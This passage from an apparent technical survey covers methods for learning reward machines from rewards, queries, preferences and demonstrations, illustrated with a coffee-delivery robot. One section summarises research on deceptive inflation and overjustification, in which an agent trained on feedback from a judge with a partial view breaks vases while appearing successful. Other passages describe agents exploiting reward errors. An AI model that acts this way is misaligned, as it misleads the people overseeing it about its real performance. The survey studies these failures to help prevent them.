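steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and |U| the number of nodes. For the coffee grid, with 108 squares and four nodes, that is about 3 × 10³³ steps. Much shorter episodes were enough in practice. On an office grid of the same size, with episodes of 1,000 steps, the agent learned the best policies within 150,000 training steps. Two baselines reached only 60% of the best reward in 200,000. These experiments used a faster search, which merges nodes for as long as the machine still fits the record but doesn't guarantee convergence.

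The learned machine is reliable only for label sequences that can occur where the agent trained. In a driving example, the agent learned a machine that differed from the true one but agreed with it on every sequence that could occur there. An agent trained on the published coffee grid never encounters a vase on the office square, so its machine could give the wrong reward in a building where the office square has one.

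These methods recover the reward as given, including its errors. If the robot's reward program has no node for "delivered" and rewards the robot for stepping in and out of the office, a perfect learner reproduces that fault. The learned machine may still help the designer notice it, because a repeated reward is easier to see in a diagram with two nodes than in program code. But nothing in the record shows that the designer meant to give the reward only once.

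### Missing labels and noisy rewards

Most of these methods need labels from the designer. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) presents a method that needs none and looks instead for moves that earned different rewards on different occasions. On the coffee grid, the last step into the office earns 1 in the successful run and 0 in the run that skips the coffee. Some earlier move must have changed the machine's node, and the program looks for the machine with the fewest such moves.

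Of these two runs, only the successful one had the robot step onto the coffee square and off it again, so either step could be the trigger. More runs might settle which one it was. In their experiments, Hyde and Santos also assumed that a machine never returns to a node it has left, which rules out a task such as delivering fresh coffee all day.

If labels are faulty, there may be no reward machine that fits every episode. For example, if a detector sometimes misses the coffee, the same label sequence can earn 1 in one episode and 0 in another. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) warns that the search may then try larger and larger machines, and suggests limiting the number of nodes and keeping the last machine that worked.

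Rewards can also be noisy. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives the example of a miner who sells ore at fluctuating prices. If the same events earn 0.95 one day and 1.04 the next, an ordinary learner either finds no machine or adds nodes to fit the noise. In a stochastic reward machine, each transition has a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed number. The learner is given the largest possible deviation, ε, and accepts a machine if every recorded reward lies within ε of its transition's average. With ε = 0.1, one transition with an average between 0.94 and 1.05 fits both rewards.

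The learner needs only the averages, because two machines with the same average rewards have the same best policies. It can fail when noise hides a real difference. For example, if one transition's rewards are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and another's from 0.1 to 0.2, their averages are 0.5 and 0.15. But the learner has to allow for noise of ε = 0.5, so it may treat the two transitions as the same. In two case studies, the method did better than ordinary learners and a simpler method that averages the noise away. It doesn't correct systematic errors, because a program that wrongly gives a reward of about 1 for each repeat delivery looks like a correct program with some noise.

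### Learning by asking questions

An agent that only records rewards may never try the history that would reveal a mistake. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that chooses which histories to ask about. It learns a finite automaton from a teacher who answers two types of question. In the version for reward machines, the learner uses a membership query to ask what rewards a sequence of events earns, and an equivalence query to ask whether a complete machine is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must give a counterexample, a sequence for which the machine gives the wrong rewards.

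L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row represents a history, each column represents a possible continuation, and each entry gives the reward for the last event when the continuation follows the history. If two histories have different rows, they must lead to different nodes, because some continuation earns different rewards after them. L* assigns histories with equal rows to the same node until it finds a reason to separate them.

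In the task of delivering coffee once, the only labels are "coffee" and "office". The table starts with the empty history and the continuations "coffee" and "office", which both earn 0. L* then extends the history by one event. The row for "office" is again 0, 0, but the row for "coffee" is 0, 1, because a visit to the office would now earn the reward. This row is new, so L* creates a second node and extends "coffee" by one event. The row for "coffee, coffee" is 0, 1 and the row for "coffee, office" is 0, 0. Both match existing nodes, so every transition now has a destination.

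After these ten entries, L* makes its first conjecture, a machine with two nodes, "no coffee" and "has coffee". Entering the office from "has coffee" gives a reward of 1 and returns the machine to "no coffee", so the machine rewards every delivery.

The teacher refutes the conjecture with the sequence coffee, office, coffee, office. The conjecture gives the rewards 0, 1, 0, 1, but the correct rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0. L* adds the sequence and all its beginnings to the table as histories. The empty history and "coffee, office" still have equal rows, but fetching coffee and taking it to the office earns a reward only after the empty history. L* therefore adds "coffee, office" as a third continuation, which makes their rows differ.

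| History | Then coffee | Then office | Then coffee, office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee, office | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every other history in the table has one of these three rows. The second conjecture therefore has three nodes, and it is correct.

L* needs at most as many equivalence queries as the machine has nodes, and the number of membership queries grows only polynomially with the number of nodes. But each event is a set of labels, and every extra label doubles the number of possible sets, so with ten labels there are 1,024 sets to try at each node.

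### Who answers the equivalence query

A reward program can compute the reward for a sequence, but it can't check whether a whole machine is correct. Random tests can be used instead, but they will miss the error in the first conjecture unless at least one test includes two deliveries. If one random episode in 100 includes two deliveries, the chance that 100 tests all miss the error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Rens and Raskin point out that a finite set of tests can be complete if the designer knows an upper limit on the number of nodes.

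In their later work, Rens and colleagues let the agent test each conjecture by acting on it. They prove that an agent following the conjecture's best policy either earns the predicted average reward in the long run or finds a counterexample. The robot would find a counterexample to the two-node machine as soon as it delivered a second coffee and got no reward.

However, an agent that doesn't know about a reward has no reason to look for it. Rens and colleagues therefore ask an expert for an average reward that is certainly achievable. If the conjecture predicts a lower average, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. If the expert's figure is too high, the agent may search forever. In three small tasks, the method found the correct machine after averages of 835, 850 and 6,060 membership queries.

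To answer a membership query, the agent has to act out the sequence in the query. Rens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and can plan the quickest way to do this. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption and train the agent with a temporary reward of 1 for each successive event in the sequence. If the agent hasn't produced the sequence after 500 episodes, the algorithm records a provisional "no", which it changes if the sequence turns up later.

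In an office task with four visits in a fixed order, this method learned the best policy in about 0.2 million steps, while three other methods had not learned it after 1 million. On a task with six visits, it needed 4.0 million steps, only about 11% fewer than the 4.5 million needed by the earlier SAT-based method.

In these experiments the answers to L*'s questions came from the environment's own reward, so L* also learned the reward as given. To learn the intended reward, it would need a person as the teacher. A person could easily answer the ten membership queries in the coffee example, but none of them includes a second delivery, so the person would have to notice the mistake by looking at the two-node machine. Siu and colleagues' participants often misjudged specifications, which suggests that people may find such an equivalence query hard to answer correctly. If the person approves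 the machine and it is then used to compute the agent's reward, the agent will never find a counterexample, because it will receive 1 for every delivery.

### Comparing and scoring sequences

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to give each a number. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) adapts L* to such comparisons in an algorithm called REMAP. Its table contains unknowns instead of rewards. The teacher compares two sequences, and if they are equally good, REMAP replaces their two unknowns with one. Once the table is complete, a solver chooses numbers that satisfy all the comparisons. The teacher must still answer equivalence queries and give the correct value with each counterexample.

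REMAP always finds the smallest correct automaton if the teacher makes no mistakes. It needs at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries, where n is the number of nodes and k the number of different rewards. REMAP attaches rewards to nodes rather than transitions, so single coffee delivery takes four nodes and at most five equivalence queries. In the experiments, REMAP used about 0.21·N·ln N comparisons, where N is the number of different sequences in the table. For 1,000 sequences that is about 1,460 comparisons, whereas L* would use 1,000 membership queries.

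REMAP's teacher ranks sequences by the reward for their last event, not by their total reward. It must prefer "coffee, office" to "coffee, office, coffee, office", because the last event earns 1 in the shorter sequence and 0 in the longer one. A person comparing whole episodes might call them equal, since each contains one rewarded delivery.

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP with simulated teachers on 14 tasks from an office grid and a Minecraft-like game. With exact equivalence queries, it always learned the correct machine. When random samples replaced those queries, it learned the correct machine more often as the sample size increased. To be 95% sure that the machine is wrong on at most 1% of sequences, the teacher needs 369 samples for the first equivalence query and about 70 more for each later query than for the one before it.

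A 1% error tolerance gives little protection against an agent that seeks out the errors, just as a low average error rate gives little protection in a detector. If double deliveries make up less than 1% of the samples, a machine that rewards every delivery is within the tolerance, and the agent will make as many deliveries as it can.

Another approach asks only for a score for each whole episode. Early, Bewley and colleagues, in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, presented in 2022, train a neural network with a memory h to explain the score G as a sum of rewards:

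G = sum over t of r(s_t, a_t, h_(t+1)), where h_(t+1) = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t).

The memory has the same role as the node of a reward machine, but it consists of continuous numbers, and the designer doesn't have to supply any labels. In one task, treasure was worth nothing until the agent had fetched a key, and the network's only input was the agent's position. The mean squared error of the predicted episode scores was 7.8 for a network without memory and 0.39 for the best overall design. Another design had a slightly lower error of 0.36, but its error on individual rewards was about ten times as large, so it was worse at identifying which steps made an episode good.

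Across five tasks, agents trained on the best design's rewards did nearly as well as agents with the true reward and memory, and on two tasks did better. A program that knew the true reward produced all the scores. When Early and colleagues swapped scores between episodes to imitate human error, they usually had to swap at least 30% before the best design became as inaccurate as the network without memory.

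A similar problem arises when the learner can't observe the full state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) notes that a reward model without memory can't distinguish histories that end in the same observation. Estimating the hidden state from the history can help, but only if the estimates are good enough.

### When the judge sees only part of the episode

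Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an agent on a reward learned from people's judgements, typically comparisons. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the judge sees less than the agent does. In their model, the judge estimates the return of each episode from what is visible. If the two estimates differ by d, the judge prefers the better-looking episode with probability

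1 / (1 + exp(−β·d)),

where β measures how consistently the judge chooses. With unlimited comparisons, a learner can work out d for every pair of views.

Suppose a judge sees the coffee robot only through a camera at the office door. A delivery is worth 1 if the robot broke no vases on the way, and any other outcome is worth 0. When a cup arrives, the judge thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot broke no vases, so the judge values the delivery at 0.9. A learner that ignores the judge's limited view assigns 0.9 to every delivery, including those with broken vases. With discounting, the robot then walks over a vase whenever that is quicker.

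Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy makes the judge overestimate the robot's performance by more than the best policy would. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. One of their simulated agents produced a long installation log that the user didn't want, to show that the installation had worked. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same view, and no policy that maximizes the true reward also maximizes the judge's estimate of it, then any policy that maximizes the estimate must show at least one of these faults.

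They propose including the judge's beliefs in the learning process. In the coffee example, the learner would then know that the feedback fixes only an average. If x is the value of a clean delivery and y the value of a delivery with a broken vase, then

0.9·x + 0.1·y = 0.9.

The true values, x = 1 and y = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do x = 0 and y = 9. An agent that optimises the second pair breaks a vase on every delivery and earns nothing under the true reward. More comparisons can't rule this pair out, because the judge's view is the same either way. Lang and colleagues show that such ambiguity can allow arbitrarily high regret, the loss compared with the best policy. Some rewards that fit all the feedback lead to even worse behaviour than trying to look good.

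Lang and colleagues tested the remedy in two simulated software-installation tasks, each with two settings, where the learner knew the judge's beliefs exactly. Ordinary learning failed in all four cases, while learning that used the beliefs found the best policy in three. It succeeded in both settings of the task where the feedback determined the returns up to a constant. In the other task it succeeded in only one setting, which they attribute to luck. They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns.

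People's actual beliefs are harder to determine. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing what people believed about an agent's abilities also changed their preferences. For some cases, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler step of training the reward model only on what the judge saw. The model then can't attribute a preference to details hidden from the judge, but in the coffee example it still couldn't distinguish a clean delivery from one with a broken vase.

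*RLHS* (2025) instead has people judge behaviour after seeing a simulation of its consequences. This would help with the vases only if the simulation showed the corridor. Lang and colleagues also mention the option of combining many judgements from partial views, which are easy to collect, with a few from full views, which take more effort. If a camera showed the corridor for some of the comparisons, the judge could compare a clean delivery directly with one that broke a vase, and the learner could estimate x and y separately.

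## Inferring a reward machine from demonstrations

A designer who can't write a correct reward may still be able to do the task. If they carry one cup of coffee to the office, walk around the decorations and then stop, they show that the order matters, that the decorations matter and that one delivery is enough. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of a demonstrator who is trying to maximise it. The learner receives states and actions but no rewards, so it can't copy a mistake from a badly written reward.

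### Why ordinary IRL fails on these tasks

Many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour. If every action earns 0, every policy is optimal, so a reward of zero fits any demonstration. An IRL method therefore needs a rule for choosing among rewards. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the demonstrator's probability of taking a path grows exponentially with the path's total reward, so a path that earns 1 more is about 2.7 times as likely. The method then looks for the reward that makes the recorded paths most probable, which rules out zero reward if the demonstrator clearly prefers some paths to others.

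Most IRL methods look for a Markov reward, whose best policy depends only on the current state. But in the successful coffee run from the first section, the agent goes left from square (4,6) on its first visit and down on its second. To a learner that ignores history, the demonstrator appears to go left or down with equal frequency. An agent that copies those frequencies will arrive at the office without coffee in half its runs.

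Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested memoryless IRL on three tasks in which a simulated aerial vehicle has to visit certain kinds of region in a certain order. The hardest task is to visit an area of buildings, then trees, barrels and stones, and then buildings again, and any other order counts as failure. On ten new maps, the trained agents completed the three tasks in 0.2%, 2% and 0.3% of runs.

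Agents with one memory bit for each kind of region did much better on the first two tasks (93% and 89%) but completed the hardest one only 11% of the time. Memarian and colleagues attribute the low rate to the repeated region, because the second visit to the buildings changes none of the bits. The bits still distinguish the first trip to the buildings from the trip back, so a policy could in principle complete the task with them. The training method may therefore also have contributed to the failure.

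Topper and colleagues' method learns an automaton with L* and then runs IRL on the product MDP. For each sequence that L* queries, the demonstrator acts it out and the environment reports whether it completes the task. They point out that these reports give the learner information about the reward that ordinary IRL does not use. The method completed the first task 95% of the time and the hardest 96%.

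*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) uses only demonstrations and a labelling function. The method searches for an automaton in which the current node and label allow as few next labels as possible, then runs maximum-entropy IRL on the product of the automaton and the environment. It worked on four office tasks where two standard methods without memory failed.

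An automaton that predicts labels well may not be the one that the reward depends on. For the task of delivering both coffee and mail, the method inferred an automaton with six nodes, although four are enough. Its first transition occurred at location D, which is irrelevant to the task but which the expert had passed through on the way to the coffee. With a simulated robot arm, the method learned three tasks but did worse than the baselines on a fourth, whose correct automaton has seven nodes.

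### Inferring pass-or-fail rules

Another approach is to infer a rule that a whole episode either satisfies or breaks, which amounts to a history-dependent reward of 1 or 0. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that must reach a recharging tile without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must also visit a drying tile before it recharges. The robot already has the rules for recharging and lava, and a human operator gives five demonstrations to convey the rule about water.

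The method compares how often the demonstrator satisfies a candidate rule with how often a robot taking random actions would. If all n demonstrations satisfy the rule and random behaviour satisfies it with probability q, the rule's score is proportional to

(1/q)ⁿ.

With five demonstrations, a rule that random behaviour satisfies 10% of the time scores 100,000, while a rule that random behaviour satisfies half the time scores 32. The strictest rule that the demonstrations satisfy therefore scores highest. If every possible rule were a candidate, that would be one that permits only the five demonstrated paths, so the designer has to limit the candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used a small grammar that generates 930 rules, and their program found exactly the intended rule about water in about 95 seconds.

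They also show how a learned Markov reward can go wrong. On a map without water, maximum-entropy IRL produced a reward that led the robot around the lava to a recharging tile. When they removed one recharging tile, the same reward and discount factor sent the robot into the lava. The inferred rule forbids lava outright, so no trade-off between rewards can make lava worthwhile.

Later work made this inference faster and more tolerant of errors. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) turns the problem into a series of searches for a small automaton that fits a set of example strings. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows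 for sensors that record some labels wrongly, but someone has to mark each recording as good or bad behaviour.

The learner needs a reward machine with several reward values to represent that strong coffee is worth twice as much as weak coffee. A pass-or-fail rule can't express this.

### Scoring every candidate machine

Topper and colleagues use Bayesian inference to find such a machine from demonstrations alone. They start with a model of an imperfect expert. Let Q(s, u, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and node u and acting optimally afterwards. The expert then chooses a with probability

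P(a | s, u) = exp(α·Q(s, u, a)) / sum over all actions a′ of exp(α·Q(s, u, a′)).

This formula is a softmax, in which α measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. With γ = 0.9, going left at the start of the coffee run has a value of about 0.73, while going down first adds two moves and lowers the value to about 0.59. The expert would go left about twice as often as down with α = 5, and about 1,000 times as often with α = 50, the setting used in the experiments.

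The learner isn't given the reward machine, so it can't observe which node the expert is in. It records each step of the demonstration with the labels that came before that step. To test a candidate machine, it runs those labels through the candidate to find the node at each step. Each step then consists of a state, a node and an action in the candidate's product MDP, where ordinary Bayesian IRL applies.

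Suppose one candidate requires coffee before the office, and another gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to the office, with or without coffee. Under the candidate that ignores coffee, the expert's first move, to the left, is a mistake because it lowers the return from 0.9 to about 0.73. With α = 50, the expert would make this mistake about once in 5,000 tries. Under the candidate that requires coffee, the move is correct and almost certain. The other three moves are equally probable under both candidates, so the first move alone favours the correct machine by about 5,000 to 1.

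Bayes' rule combines this evidence with a prior, the probability of each machine before any demonstration:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)·P(R),

where R is a machine and D the set of demonstrations. The prior favours simple machines. Each transition has a probability of 3/4 of giving no reward and 3/5 of leading back to the same node. With three nodes and two possible rewards, every additional rewarded transition makes a machine three times less probable, and so does every additional transition to a different node.

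There are too many machines to score them all, so the program uses simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective. It starts with a random machine and changes some of its transitions and rewards at random. If the new machine R₂ scores better than the old one R₁, the program keeps it. Otherwise it keeps R₂ with probability

(P(D | R₂) / P(D | R₁))^(1/T) · P(R₂) / P(R₁),

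where T, the temperature, falls during the search. The number of changes per step falls as well. In early experiments, the program changed only one transition at a time and got stuck, because a better machine often differed in several places at once. It skips machines that never give a reward, and at the end it returns the best machine it has seen.

The temperature keeps the evidence from dominating the search. If one coffee run favours the correct machine by 5,000 to 1, a hundred such runs favour it by 5,000¹⁰⁰ to 1. The starting temperature of 100,000 reduces that ratio to about 1.01 to 1, so the program moves almost freely between the two machines. The final temperature of 300 reduces it to about 17 to 1. The temperature doesn't apply to the prior, so a 3 to 1 preference for the simpler machine still has some influence. The final score therefore gives the prior more weight than Bayes'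 rule would, and is not a true posterior probability.

### Three grid worlds

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first was the recharging task of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. The second was coffee delivery, where the agent has a 10% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The third was a variant of the coffee task in which one coffee machine makes strong coffee, worth 2 at the office, and the other makes weak coffee, worth 1. They ran the search three times for each task, trained an agent on the best reward machine, and measured the agent's average true reward over 100 episodes.

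| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 3 | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Strong or weak coffee | 4 | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner can do better than the expert because the expert is designed to follow the softmax model and so sometimes chooses a poor action, while the learner always takes the best action it has learned.

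For the coffee task, the inferred machine was exactly right. It needs only three nodes because "decoration broken" and "delivered" can share one, since no reward follows either. The other two machines each contained an error that didn't affect the results. The recharging machine rewarded the robot even when it was wet. The expert had rarely recharged while wet, so the demonstrations contained little evidence about this case. The error made no difference because the best route in this grid doesn't cross water.

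In the machine for strong and weak coffee, breaking a decoration while carrying strong coffee leads to the node for weak coffee instead of ending all reward. An agent with this machine expects a reward of 1 if it breaks the decoration and 2 if it goes around it. With γ = 0.9, it would walk over the decoration in any building where that saved at least seven steps.

The method requires a lot of prior knowledge, because the designer has to supply the labels, the transition probabilities, the possible reward values and the exact number of nodes. The program must also solve a complete product MDP for each candidate, and it tried 10,000 candidates for the four-node task. The method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues would be even slower here, because it first checks every pair of candidates to see whether one rule implies the other. With 930 rules there are about 432,000 pairs, but Topper and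 colleagues had millions of candidates and estimated that comparing the pairs would take weeks or months.

### Ruling machines out

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) eliminate reward machines that can't have produced the demonstrated behaviour, instead of scoring candidates one by one. Their learner starts with a table they call a prefix tree policy, which gives the demonstrator's action probabilities in each state after each possible sequence of labels, up to a certain length.

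The demonstrator's choice depends only on the state and the node, so if the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two label sequences, those sequences lead to different nodes. On square (4,6), the coffee robot goes left after the sequence "nothing" and down after "nothing, coffee, nothing". These sequences end in different nodes, so the machine needs at least two. The converse doesn't hold, because a demonstrator may act the same way in two different nodes.

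A SAT solver can search for a machine consistent with all such pairs. The program creates a yes-or-no variable for every possible transition, such as "coffee leads from node 1 to node 2". Each label must lead from each node to exactly one node, and the two sequences in every pair must end in different nodes. The program starts with one node and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution.

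In the coffee example, with two nodes and the labels "nothing", "coffee" and "office", there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of transitions. The single pair from square (4,6) rules out 48 of them. If the designer also knows that it doesn't matter how long a label lasts, then a label that leads into a node never leads out of it, and only three sets remain. In all three, "coffee" leads from node 1 to node 2 and "nothing" leaves the node unchanged. They differ only in what happens at the office.

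The learner can answer that question if it watches the demonstrator for long enough after the delivery. If the demonstrator returns to (4,6) and goes left for another cup, "office" must lead back to node 1, and every delivery is rewarded. If the demonstrator wanders at random because only one delivery is rewarded, it has now acted in three different ways on the same square, so the machine needs a third node.

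Up to this point the learner has only the nodes and transitions. To find the rewards, Shehab and colleagues assume that the demonstrator maximises its expected return plus a bonus for randomness, which again leads to softmax behaviour. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the action probabilities satisfy

log π(a | s, u) = sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a)·[ρ(u, L(s′)) + γ·V(s′, u′)] − V(s, u),

where u′ is the node that follows u on reading L(s′), and V(s, u) is the value of being in state s and node u. The learner knows π, p and γ. The unknown rewards ρ and values V appear only in sums, so finding them means solving a system of linear equations.

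### How much history is enough

A task may have a stage that begins only after a very long sequence of labels, so the learner might stop watching too soon. Shehab and colleagues prove that it never needs sequences longer than

|S| · u_max²,

where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of nodes. With the action probabilities for all sequences up to that length, the method returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. This means that the optimal policies of the two machines give the same action probabilities in every state after every label sequence that can occur in the environment.

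To see why, suppose the true machine and a learned machine read the same labels. At each step, the situation consists of the environment state and each machine's current node, so there are at most |S| · u_max² situations. A sequence with more steps than this must repeat a situation. The steps between the two occurrences form a loop, and removing it doesn't change the final state or either machine's final node. So if a long pair of sequences shows that the learned machine is wrong, a pair without loops does too, and the learner has already checked all of those pairs.

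For the coffee grid, with 108 squares and up to four nodes, the limit is 1,728 labels. There are far too many possible sequences of that length for the theorem to give a practical method. Much shorter sequences can be enough. In one experiment, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid had to patrol four rooms repeatedly in order. The theorem's limit was 256 labels, but sequences of up to 6 labels left only six solutions, all of which were the true machine with its nodes numbered differently.

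The layout of the environment affects how long the sequences must be. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, the agent needed five labels instead of three to reach the last node, and the method needed sequences of up to 9 labels. On the original grid, knowing that the duration of a label doesn't matter reduced the number of pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from about 7 seconds to 0.8.

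### From exact probabilities to recorded behaviour

In practice, the learner estimates the action probabilities from a limited number of demonstrations, so two estimates almost always differ slightly by chance. Treating every small difference as real would make the solver add unneeded nodes. Shehab and colleagues therefore count a pair only if its estimates differ by more than chance can plausibly explain.

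Their formula gives the amount of data this takes. With four actions and a tolerated error probability of 5%, 13 visits after each of the two sequences are enough if the demonstrator always goes left after one and always goes down after the other. If the demonstrator goes left 60% of the time after one sequence and 50% after the other, and down the rest of the time, the learner needs about 1,270 visits after each.

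More demonstrations rule out more machines. In one task, a robot had to stack three blocks in a series of three arrangements. With 1,000 demonstrations, 24 solutions remained, and with 5,000 there were four. With a million there were two, both of which were the true machine with its states numbered differently.

Some false pairs still pass the test, and a single one can make the problem unsolvable. The error-tolerant version of the method therefore uses a MAX-SAT solver, which looks for a proper machine that satisfies as many pairs as possible. Shehab and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. They trained the arm with deep reinforcement learning, recorded a million trajectories, and divided its positions and speeds into about 17 million states.

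Between 1.4% and 1.9% of the resulting pairs were false. The exact solver found no machine. The error-tolerant solver found two, not counting machines that differed only in how their states were numbered. It found the same two when the researchers used the true machine to remove the false pairs, so the false pairs had not changed the result. The ambiguity remained because the demonstrations were consistent with both machines.

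They also applied the method to 200 trajectories, each 22 steps long, recorded from real thirsty mice exploring a maze with 127 locations in the dark. The only labels were water, home and everywhere else. With a limit of two nodes, the method found a single machine, which changes node when the mouse reaches the water. This agrees with earlier studies, in which thirsty mice first looked for water and then explored or went home.

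The rewards fitted much less well. On the researchers' measure, the distance from the mice's estimated policy was 2.66 for the policy derived from the learned rewards and 2.97 for a completely random policy. Allowing a third node made the distance 2.71. Part of the problem was missing data, since about 92% of the estimated action probabilities were zero and had to be raised to 0.05 for the calculation to work. Nobody knows the mice's true reward machine, so the result shows that the method can produce a plausible structure from real data but not that the structure is correct.

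### Learning the labels as well

All of these methods depend on a labelling function. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. Its learner receives only the squares the demonstrator visited and how the demonstrator acted afterwards. The solver has extra variables for each square's label and searches for labels and transitions together. The same limit of |S| · u_max² now applies to the number of squares in a path.

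On the patrol grid, paths of up to 9 squares were enough to recover both the machine and the division of the grid into rooms. The solver returned 36 solutions, which differed only in how the nodes and labels were numbered. The result was the same when the rooms had irregular shapes. In a warehouse task, the method also identified the pickup point, the drop-off point and the four squares of a danger zone without information about their locations.

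Without labels, however, the learner can't group similar histories, and the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. The patrol task had about 414 million pairs of paths after which the demonstrator acted differently, and storing them took 24.76 GB. The researchers therefore added a version that queries only selected paths.

The learner starts with all paths of up to 6 squares, which leave 1,152 solutions. It then takes a sample of these solutions and looks for two longer paths that end at the same square and lead to the same node in about half of the sample. It asks how the demonstrator would act after each path. If the actions differ, every solution in which the paths lead to the same node must be wrong, so one question can eliminate about half of the solutions. Five such answers would in theory reduce the 1,152 solutions to the final 36. If the actions are the same, the learner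 can't eliminate any solutions, because different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

| | All paths | Selected paths |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path | 9 squares | 13 squares |
| Pairs with different behaviour | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The selective version reached the correct answer in 96.6% of 30 trials with a sample of 200 solutions, and in 83.3% with a sample of 100. When the program chose its questions at random, an average of 378 solutions remained. The time saved is smaller than the memory saved because both versions have to solve a large initial problem, which took 2,350 of the selective version's 3,545 seconds.

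A teacher who judges sequences gives more information per question than a demonstrator who only acts. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) select a sequence that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects, then ask the teacher whether it is acceptable, so either answer eliminates at least one formula. Their program identified all 36 target formulas with fewer than seven questions on average after ten initial examples, although the teacher was simulated and never made a mistake.

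Shehab and colleagues describe their extension as a foundation rather than a finished tool. It assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities, including those after any path the learner asks about. With a human demonstrator, the learner would have to have the person follow a chosen path many times and record what they did next.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the learner observes | What the designer supplies | Result |
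|---|---|---|---|
| Memarian and colleagues | Demonstrations and pass-or-fail answers | Labels | An automaton and a reward for each of its nodes |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | Demonstrations | Labels, transition probabilities, candidate rules | The most probable pass-or-fail rule |
| Topper and colleagues | Demonstrations | Labels, transition probabilities, reward values, exact number of nodes | The best machine found by the search |
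| Shehab and colleagues (2025) | Action probabilities or many demonstrations | Labels, maximum number of nodes, transition probabilities for the rewards | All the smallest machines that fit |
| Shehab and colleagues (2026) | Exact action probabilities, also after chosen paths | Maximum number of nodes | All machines and labellings that fit |

The Bayesian method handles noise more naturally, because an occasional mistake by the expert only lowers a machine's probability. It also combines weak evidence from many steps, whereas the constraint method uses a difference in behaviour only once it is statistically clear. But the Bayesian search returns one machine, so the designer can't tell from it whether another would have explained the demonstrations equally well. The SAT solver can list the alternatives, as it did for the robot arm, and the designer can then look for a demonstration that distinguishes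 them.

The two approaches also slow down for different reasons. Each additional node greatly increases the number of machines the Bayesian search might have to consider, and it must solve a product MDP for each one it tries. The constraint method can find the transitions without knowing how the environment works, but the number of pairs grows exponentially with the length of the histories. A task with few nodes can therefore still be hard for the constraint method if the events that matter are far apart in time.

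Both groups tested their methods mainly on demonstrations from programs that followed a known task and behaved almost exactly as the learner assumed. A person demonstrating coffee delivery may hesitate, take a habitual route or stop to talk to a colleague, and a learner that models behaviour as softmax must treat all of this as an attempt to earn reward.

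## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Even if a demonstrator behaves exactly as the learner assumes, and the learner can watch for as long as it likes, it may be unable to tell two reward machines apart because both lead to the same behaviour. The theorem of Shehab and colleagues therefore guarantees only a policy-equivalent machine, which may not be the true one.

Demonstrations don't reveal some differences because the environment never exposes them, like the missing rule about a vase on the office square. Other differences concern events that do occur but don't affect what the demonstrator does next.

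### A trap that looks like success

In one of Shehab and colleagues' tasks, a robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles, with 60 possible arrangements. The robot has to produce a first arrangement and then a second, without passing through a bad one. The true machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after success. If the robot passes through the bad arrangement, it gets 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four nodes: the start, "first arrangement done", success and the trap.

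The robot earns 1 per step after success and 0 per step in the trap, whatever it does. The demonstrator therefore has no reason to prefer any action in either node, and it acts at random in both. From its behaviour alone, a run that succeeded looks the same as a run that went through the bad arrangement first.

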